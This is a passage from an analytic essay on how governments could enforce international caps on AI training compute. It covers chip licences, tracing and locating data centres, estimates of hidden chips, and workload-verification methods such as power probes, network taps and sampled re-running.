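Limiting the total amount of computation requires caps on both running time and speed. A system limited to 10^20 FLOP/s, the speed Aguirre proposes, could do at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. A faster system could do more in that time, and a system running at the speed limit would reach 10^27 operations, Aguirre's training cap, after 116 days.

Aguirre caps the speed of finished systems, for which speed matters more than duration, but does not limit how long they may run. He warns that a superintelligence could work hundreds of times faster than people. If a system thinks a thousand times faster than its supervisors, it does about six weeks of thinking in an hour, so requiring it to stop every evening would not help them much.

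His number is high if the aim is to keep AI near human speed. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, as Carlsmith thought more likely than not, the cap would allow one system to do the work of 100,000 people. The system might not think 100,000 times as fast as one person, though, because some thinking has to happen in sequence.

Slowing the chips in a large data centre could also create warning time where there is none. The MIRI draft lets inspectors limit the speed of chips in monitored sites, mainly to help them tell whether the chips are running old models or training new ones. If 100,000 H100s were limited to 1 percent of their normal speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 29 days instead of seven hours. However, permitted work on those chips would be slowed by the same amount.

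### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Inspectors would have less to do if each chip kept track of time and stopped when its licence ran out. Specialists call this offline licensing, because the chip can check its licence without an internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that manufacturers could add by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it.

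The licence is a small file that names one chip and sets how many clock cycles (ticks of its internal clock) the chip may run for. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. If the licence is genuine and unused, the chip records it as used and begins counting down. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days at just under two billion cycles a second. To halt AI development in an emergency, the regulator would stop issuing licences.

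Clock cycles measure how long a chip has run, not how much work it has done. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because time is easy to regulate. Other designs count the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that unlocks a set number of operations or transfers to and from memory. The Compute Pause Button described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would give each chip a FLOP budget, which a regulator could renew or decline to renew depending on the risks at the time. A FLOP budget is closer to what a training cap tries to limit, but it is harder to meter.

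*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, describes a version in which a chip would slow to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired, instead of stopping. That would ruin the value of a few stolen chips. It would be less effective against a very large cluster, because 100,000 chips at 1 percent are as fast as 1,000 working normally and could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in the same 29 days.

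The length of a licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop a computer. A licence can interrupt a forbidden run only if it expires before the run is finished, which on 100,000 H100s requires licences that last less than seven hours. But Petrie notes that a chip may have only enough secure memory to record tens or hundreds of used licences in its lifetime. If a chip lasts five years and can record 100, each licence has to last 18 days, and in that time a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip could instead request fresh permission from the regulator each time, which avoids the memory problem but makes the system more complicated. Offline licences are therefore much better at shutting down a country's chips over a few weeks than at enforcing a low training cap on a large cluster.

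They are also indiscriminate. Petrie's chip does not detect whether it is training a dangerous model or running a hospital's software, which is partly why its design is simple. A regulator who withheld licences from a data centre would stop both.

### How ready expiring licences are

The basic idea is already in commercial use. Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, a scheme it calls Intel On Demand. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, compares chip licences to the product keys that unlock ordinary software. But few people who buy a processor have a government's resources for breaking into it, and CNAS says the existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against determined opponents.

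Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year and a more secure hardware version in two to four. The public documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed hardware-enforced licences among the mechanisms that need research and development, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A project started today would reach that point between 2032 and 2034, years after some forecast dates for AI that can replace human researchers. Scher and colleagues think that adding the mechanisms to existing chips might take only one or two years once governments know where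 the chips are.

All these designs share several weaknesses. An owner has unlimited time alone with the chip and may be able to tamper with it, although tampering reliably with thousands of chips would be much harder than tampering with one. Anyone who obtained the regulator's secret key could forge licences for every chip. Owners could save up licences in advance and keep running their chips for months after a regulator had ordered a halt. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, asking for proof that owners have used their old licences before issuing new ones, and inspecting chips without notice. Owners might also decline to install the firmware on chips they already have, unless a government made installation a condition of buying more.

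Newer designs make tampering harder. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across each chip, each of which would independently check for permission and block some essential function without it. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about half a percent of the transistors on an H100. This would work only for future chips. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case around the chip. The single processor is easier to protect physically, but the whole system depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

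The political objection may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's AI industry, along with any hospitals, banks or armed forces that depend on it. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would make abuse harder, but it would also let a few of them cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will find remote control over their chips unacceptable, and notes that nobody has yet produced a detailed design for sharing that control.

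## Finding the most powerful computers

A government must know a computer exists to inspect it or withhold its licence. The largest sites are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that governments could locate large sites within days or weeks. A state that already had the chips could probably hide much smaller clusters of 5,000 chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

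The lower the legal limit, the smaller the sites inspectors need to find. For example, a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts before cooling. At 40 percent utilization, it would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in six days and could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about four months. It would take 16 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP.

### Following chips from the factory

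Few companies make AI chips, so investigators can start with the number produced and trace the chips through sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that investigators can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million chips at most, but it is presumably far smaller because the missing chips are unlikely to all have the same owner.

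Sales records can show who bought even a single chip, but not where it is now, and a chip that has been resold is hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite US export controls, or about 3 percent of the world's stock. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of the diverted computing power, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This guess is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

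Small purchases are even harder to track. The nonprofit C4ADS, which investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips, and that buyers often hide such chips in large orders for many different products. Fifty-six chips pose no great danger, but the MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 chips.

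Compulsory registration would fill some of the gaps. Scher and colleagues would check owners' reports against distributors' financial records and interviews with technicians who know how to build data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, which would make chip factories, their customers and data centres register and accept inspections, and would require customers to get permission to resell chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs something like banks' identity checks on their customers, both to enforce its existing rules and to learn how people get around them.

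Dishonest owners will not register, but once the honest ones have, an unregistered cluster is a violation in itself, and inspectors don't have to prove what it was for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because distributed training may make buildings a less reliable sign of AI training. By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough to host part of a distributed training run. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. At that rate, a cluster built in five years would need less than 10 megawatts to match one that needs 100 megawatts today.

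### Satellite images, heat and electricity

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks its construction using satellite images, company statements and local government notices. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Only two of the three zones later got the heavy cooling equipment that AI chips need. Images showed that the first building was running by June 2025, because some of its cooling fans had coloured streaks. These streaks appear when a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment while the blades are spinning. In March 2026 there was water vapour above the first building's cooling towers but none above a second building, where a crane was still standing. In May the second building had moving fans and cars parked outside, and a third building was running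 by August.

Epoch AI estimated the site's electrical power by counting and measuring the cooling units and working out how much heat they could remove. The cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet running, implied a capacity of 286 megawatts. That fits reasonably well with the site's electrical substation, at 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, at 230. Epoch AI then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on a Spanish technology site, gives the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

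In November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The share is nearer 5.5 percent based on Epoch's late-November figure of 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2.

The images are much better evidence of electrical power than of computing capacity. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 0.85. If Huawei's buildings secretly contained chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts would support 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Horinger also tests only the measurement of a known site, because Huawei announced the project itself.

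Outsiders have catalogued many other sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses public data on more than 500 machines and finds that about 75 percent of their total performance is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. It also notes that customers can rent many of these systems from abroad, so a machine's location does not show who uses it.

Investigators have also apparently missed a project on a scale that Scher and colleagues consider hard to hide. Bloomberg News reported that Chinese companies planned to install 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in Xinjiang, in China's far west. It spoke to more than a dozen people involved in or familiar with US government investigations, and none said they had known about the construction, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Intelligence agencies may have known and kept it secret.

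Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so thermal images can show whether a large building is in operation. They can't show whether the heat comes from AI chips, other computers or a furnace, and a small cluster inside a factory would hardly change the thermal image. Electricity bills can reveal smaller sites, but many ordinary businesses use 6 megawatts, and a state could supply a secret cluster from its own power station. *How to Catch a GPU* distinguishes methods that a country can use on its own from those that need access to another country's airspace or help from its electricity companies. The second group helps little if the other country's government refuses to cooperate.

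Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to hide, but does not rule out a hidden one with full confidence.

### Informants and surprise visits

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. An informant can expose a site of any size, even one underground, but inspectors can't count on anyone coming forward. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests whistleblower programmes and other incentives for people to report hidden sites.

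MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a distributed training run secret. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that secretly obtaining hundreds of megawatts for such a run seems feasible for a state, though not trivial. MIRI's conclusion is more plausible for companies than for states, because a government can imprison people who talk and tell the electricity company not to ask questions.

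Governments could also spy on one another's projects. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies develop and use ways of monitoring AI computing power that do not require other countries' cooperation. The recommendation suggests that current methods are inadequate, though outsiders cannot know what the agencies can already do.

An agreement could allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a suspected site at short notice. Once inside, they could tell whether it held 16 chips or 5,000. But they would first need a reason to suspect that particular building, and the owner might move the chips before they arrived. At eight chips to a server, 5,000 H100s fit in 625 servers, which a few trucks could take away. The power lines and cooling plant would take much longer to remove, so an empty building might still look suspicious.

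Negotiators would also have to agree how many such visits to allow. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a number when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, points out that each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, not a finding by experts on earthquake detection. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections. An AI treaty negotiated in the same way might cover the giant data centres and leave out clusters of a few thousand chips.

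### Chips that report their location

If chips could report their location, inspectors could rely less on old sales records. A trusted server could send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer than it is.

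Location checks would work for one chip or a million, and would reveal only a rough location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that they would also help honest owners show that nobody had diverted their chips to a forbidden buyer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips.

A chip that stops replying to location checks might be stolen, broken or in a box, and inspectors could not tell where it had gone. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another machine could answer in its place. Chips without the location feature would not reply at all, and neither would those from a manufacturer outside the agreement. Location reports are therefore most useful for confirming where the known chips are, which leaves inspectors with fewer missing chips to look for.

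### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project has made the most specific estimates of how many chips would go unfound. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team thinks the US and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC could be used to find the rest.

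The team also estimates how much computing power China could gain by deliberately cheating. The team assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the US competently carries out Plan A's policies. China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent (80 percent interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation.

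Applied to a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the rough figure for late 2026, the percentages come to this (at 40 percent utilization, with all the chips working together):

| Hidden share of world computing power | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 0.75 percent | 375,000 | 2 hours | 8 days |
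| 1.4 percent | 700,000 | 1 hour | 4 days |

Even the lowest share would be enough to break the MIRI limit in less than a day. The highest share would need about 600 megawatts if the chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, or 1,500 megawatts if they were as efficient as those at Horinger. Anyone hiding that many chips would probably have to spread them over dozens of sites or leave most of them switched off.

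Plan A's scenario assumes a much larger stock, about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The team's median estimate for a secret Chinese project was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the US would discover it later, but the scenario assumes 500,000. The team is not very alarmed, because the open projects would have around 200 times as much computing power for research as a secret project with 500,000. It calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

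China might also be able to hide a larger share of its chips than Astral Codex Ten estimates. The blog writes that the US could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips in audited sites, but the range for cheating is a share of the *world's* computing power. Only about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. If that share stayed the same, 1.4 percent of the world's total would equal about 14 percent of China's.

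Past smuggling is another reason to doubt Plan A's estimate. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had already diverted about 3 percent of the world's stock by the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A estimates would go untracked. Plan A's estimate could still be right, because the plan would bring tighter controls and Chinese cooperation, and many of the smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centres that inspectors could find. The 660,000 smuggled chips would also be only 1.3 percent of a stock of 50 million. But the estimate depends on governments enforcing the rules much better than they have so far.

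One critic pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million human-sized minds if a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. A member of the team replied that this danger is the reason for restraining research and letting computing power grow, since algorithms leak to secret projects but chips do not. That is a fair answer about leaks, but a weaker one about a secret project that makes its own discoveries. Having fewer chips would still slow that project's experiments.

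Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that governments might not detect a violation fast enough. Plan A's threat to destroy the violator's newest data centres works only if the other side notices in time. Officials would also have to decide whether, for example, 50,000 chips missing from the records meant a secret project or a clerical error, and a wrong accusation could end the deal.

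Some critics think the team worries too much about secret projects. One argued that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would not want to build a dangerous AI themselves. He or she also put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70 percent. Another reader replied that each side would still gain by getting slightly ahead of the other. The team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

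### Military sites and old stockpiles

Satellite images can show cooling towers on a military base as clearly as anywhere else, but armed forces have legitimate secrets and will resist letting foreign inspectors in. An agreement could forbid large clusters on bases, but governments would still need some way to check. They might also struggle to tell military computers from civilian ones. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had ties to the army, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. An exemption for military computing could therefore cover many buildings that look civilian.

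A government could also choose a site that defeats several detection methods at once. Plan A considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, where the power need not pass through the public grid and the river could carry away the heat. In its assessment, the project would probably fail, partly because of its shortage of chips.

Chips that a government has stockpiled before an agreement are harder to find than chips in use. In storage they consume no electricity, give off no heat and need only a warehouse, so satellites and electricity records would not reveal them. Inspectors would have to depend on sales records and informants. Plan A's estimate assumes hoarding begins one year before the agreement, but a government that expected an agreement could begin earlier, while sellers were still keeping poor records. Tracking new chips now would reduce this problem even if governments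 never agreed to a limit.

### Phones and home computers

Governments could not register every phone and laptop, so a developer might try to train a model on ordinary devices instead of AI chips. The Plan A team estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten explains that many small chips are far less useful together than their combined speed suggests, because they have slow connections and small memories. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and it used AI chips in different places. The Chinese government might conceivably enlist enough devices, but not secretly.

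That argument is persuasive for the largest models but weaker for a low cap. The largest training run on public record used 500 times as much computation as the MIRI draft would allow. If the number of devices needed fell in proportion, 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the world's phones and computers would be enough to break that limit. With very roughly 7 billion in use, that is about 700,000 to 1.4 million devices, which a popular app could reach. Gaming computers are faster. On paper, about 100 RTX 4090 graphics cards, using their dedicated circuits for 16-bit AI arithmetic, match the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored, but ordinary network connections would make them much slower in practice.

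Plan A treats growth in consumer hardware as a risk for later. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might limit it with tradable permits, require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so they could not train AI, or both. At present rates production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, but could do so sooner if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

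## Checking what a known computer is used for

A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could be used to answer customers' questions, simulate the climate or complete a forbidden training run in seven hours, and a satellite image would look much the same in each case. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors at a known site must confirm both that the work the operator declares is what actually ran and that the chips did nothing else. Undeclared work is harder to check for because the operator leaves no record of it.

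Most designs assume that the operator and the inspectors belong to rival states, which is the hardest case. The operator may be hiding a training run, and the inspectors may hope to steal a model's weights, its training methods, customers' conversations or military secrets. Inspectors who could read everything on the computers would catch nearly any cheating, but few governments would allow them that access.

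### Inspectors, logs and electricity meters

The simplest method is to station inspectors in the building. Article VII of the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book would give an international agency continuous access to declared sites. The agency could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, the operator's declarations, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors on site can interview staff and see who comes and goes, how the machines are cabled together and whether a chip is switched off, but they can't see what a chip is calculating. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation, though their success would depend on how many employees took part in a violation and how loyal they were.

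AI chips already report their power draw, temperature and clock speed, and logs of these readings give more information about the calculations. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used such readings from nine types of chip to recognise training with 98 percent accuracy (Kimpson 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). Detection fell to 43 percent against the most effective disguise they tried. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a cheating operator could invent them or replay old ones (Gargiulo and Kulp 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*).

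Companies could also let auditors check their records of how they use computing power. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports on how much each company uses for AI research, safety research and customers. Kokotajlo's suggested rule that 80 percent must go to customers would need similar reports. The danger, as in financial auditing, is that a company could leave forbidden activity out of its records.

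Electricity offers an independent check on the books, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a perfect electricity meter would fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at most:

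*h* × (*a* − *b*) ÷ *c* + *E* ÷ (*c* × *M*)

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. *a* is the most energy a declared operation might use, *b* is the least, and *c* is the least a hidden operation might use. *E* is the uncertainty about energy for idling and cooling, and *M* is the number of operations the machine could do in the period. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which limits it to (1 − *h*) times the relative speed of the hidden work's number format. The smaller of the two limits applies.

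On Nvidia A100 chips, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the whole machine could do openly. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This case combines the worst value of every quantity, which may be impossible in a real schedule, but a schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy still hid at least 0.41. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions applied, the limit on hidden work fell as low as 0.059.

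If that best figure held for 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in two days, but would need more than five years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27. Energy accounting could therefore help enforce a cap as high as Aguirre's, but not one as low as MIRI's.

### Recognising training by its electrical current

Inspectors can also distinguish training from inference by measuring a chip's electricity use. After each training step, the chip updates the model's weights. This mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current, a pattern that inference lacks.

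Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even without prior examples of the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule based on a dip in current. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

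An operator who cheats might invent a fifth disguise. Kimpson therefore recorded only permitted work on an H200 and treated anything that looked different as suspicious. In November 2026 this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the model was very small, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also needs a recording that contains only permitted work. If an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made the recording, the monitor could treat later training as permitted and raise no alarm.

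Both experiments used a single chip. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. An alarm also does not prove that anyone is training a model. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), five kinds of work other than training had similar power patterns to training, and three different detectors classed each of them as training at least 97 percent of the time.

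### Recording traffic and re-running samples

A more exact method is to record what goes in and out of the data centre and repeat some of the work. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Any change to the data changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes the procedure:

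1. Inspectors fit a device called a network tap to every cable that joins the chips to the outside world. The tap copies the traffic and computes hashes of it.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic itself and can no longer alter it without detection.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed-off set of computers inside the data centre, along with the model and the settings used.
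5. Computers belonging to each side separately repeat the work and compare the results with the record. Only a brief verdict leaves the building.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for this purpose. Glass splitters copy the light in the fibre, so the operator can check that the tap sends only correct hashes, and neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The tap should stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out, because a re-run would not reproduce the traffic carrying it, but it does not stop the hidden training run itself.

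Re-running work exactly is difficult because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can eventually change a chatbot's reply. A cheating operator could blame rounding for a mismatch or hide a message in the differences. To address this, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a working draft, proposes recording the hardware, the software and the number of requests each chip handled together, so that another computer can round in exactly the same way. A proof of concept has done this for a model with 4 billion weights, which is very small by current standards.

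### How many checks are enough

Inspectors need to repeat only a small fraction of the work. Suppose the operator has to account for all machine time, in equal slots, and a share *p* of the slots contains undeclared work. Cankaya and colleagues give the chance that *k* random checks find at least one of them:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a 95 percent chance, the number of checks is

*k* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

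If 1 percent of the work is undeclared, this gives 2.996 ÷ 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so inspectors need 299 checks.

| Share of work undeclared | Checks for a 95 percent chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed to catch a run depends on the run's share of the data centre's computation, and the same run is a smaller share at a larger data centre. At 40 percent utilization, a site as large as Colossus 2 performs about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 30 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.065 percent of that, and inspectors would need about 4,600 checks a month to catch it. They would need 45 for a run of 10^26 FLOP and three for a run of 10^27.

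The calculation assumes that the operator can neither predict which slots inspectors will choose nor change the records afterwards, and that checking a guilty slot always exposes it. If a check exposed a guilty slot only half the time, inspectors would need 598 checks instead of 299. Honest work must also always pass. If one honest slot in a thousand failed because of a technical fault, 299 checks would produce at least one false accusation 26 percent of the time.

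The most doubtful assumption is that the records cover all machine time. Work that sends nothing through a tap leaves no hash for inspectors to pick for re-running. Designers therefore want to combine re-running with other evidence, such as energy readings or surprise tests of a chip's memory. In a memory test, inspectors fill the memory with random data and demand pieces of it back so quickly that the operator could not have stored them elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

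### Cryptographic reports from the chips

Inspectors could need less of their own equipment if chips produced trustworthy reports of what they were running. Many processors can already run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying it, which is called attestation. Attestation is supposed to show what a chip is running, while a location check can show roughly where it is and an expiring licence can stop it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon offer the underlying protection to cloud customers but not through their main services for running AI models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such feature. It estimates that companies could adapt existing systems to meet a legal requirement within two or three years.

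That might satisfy a government regulating its own companies. A rival government would also have to believe that the chip's maker had not built in a secret way to sign false statements. According to the working draft, nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

A mathematical proof avoids the need to trust the chip. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular reply. It works on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, but producing one takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*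 (2026).

Proving only a sample of replies would make the extra computation tolerable. If an operator had to prove one reply in 100,000, the proofs would add about 0.1 percent to the computation. A harder problem is that FlashProve covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version exactly matched those from the whole-number version. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) that Anthropic suggests such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs could show that a permitted model wrote a reply, but not that the same chips did nothing else that day.

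### Hardware unsuited to training

Inspectors would have less to watch if the hardware were too slow to train a large model in a reasonable time. *Article VII* would let the agency limit the speed of the chips, their memory, and the connections between them.

One option is to divide a data centre into small, unconnected groups of chips. Barnett estimates that running a leading model takes about 50 chips, so a group of 256 would be ample for serving customers. At 40 percent utilization, 256 H100s would need 31 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. They could still complete a 10^24 FLOP run in less than four months, so enforcing a low cap on training compute would require other checks too.

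A less restrictive option is to leave the groups connected but limit the speed of the connections. Slow connections can still carry text, but ordinary training requires the groups to exchange an adjustment for every weight after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, one exchange at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. Newer training methods compress the adjustments and exchange them less often, which could greatly reduce the delay. Nobody knows how well these methods would work across thousands of groups. The speed limit would also have to be higher for services that send video.

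Inspectors could make slow connections more effective by regularly erasing each group's memory and reloading only approved models, so that a hidden run would keep losing its progress. The working draft estimates that verified erasure would take tens of minutes for a group's fast memory and hours for its storage drives, and the chips could do no other work during that time.

A stricter measure would be to allow only chips designed for inference. Training requires storing intermediate results and changing the weights, so a chip with too little capacity for either would be poor at it. In the extreme case, a manufacturer could build one approved model's weights permanently into the circuits, so that the chip could run only that model. This would prevent training, but the chip also couldn't run better models that regulators approved later. Existing chips could not be retrofitted this way, so the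 roughly 50 million H100-equivalents already in use would still need to be monitored or replaced.

Hardware restricted to inference could still contribute to training elsewhere. During post-training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and generating these attempts is inference. A permitted data centre could do this while a small hidden cluster updated the weights, so inspectors would still need to check what the permitted models were producing and where the output went.

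### What inspectors could use today

| Stage in December 2026 | Methods |
|---|---|
| In use, though not for treaties | Inspectors, cameras, interviews, electricity meters, chips' own logs, attestation |
| Tested as prototypes | Current probes (September and November 2026), proofs of inference (November 2026) |
| Pilot under way | Network taps with re-running, on one rack of H200s |
| Proposed | Taps that neither side has to trust (June 2026), treaty limits on chip connections, a requirement for inference-only chips |

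The engineering firm Amodo is building the pilot. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring of H100 servers and will publish both its successes and its failures. Neither project had reported results when Amodo wrote the account in mid-2026. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support such work.

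Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to tapping a data centre's outside connections. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these taps would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the data centre. To monitor a permitted training run, inspectors might need taps on the much faster connections inside the data centre, which would be harder to build.

Opinions differ on how close these methods are to being usable. The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the division of computing power between training and inference among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but think cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload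 verification*, an overview by a non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. The experiments so far support the cautious view, since detectors that work on one chip are still far from a system that can monitor a million chips while a government tries to defeat it.

### Assurance and secrecy

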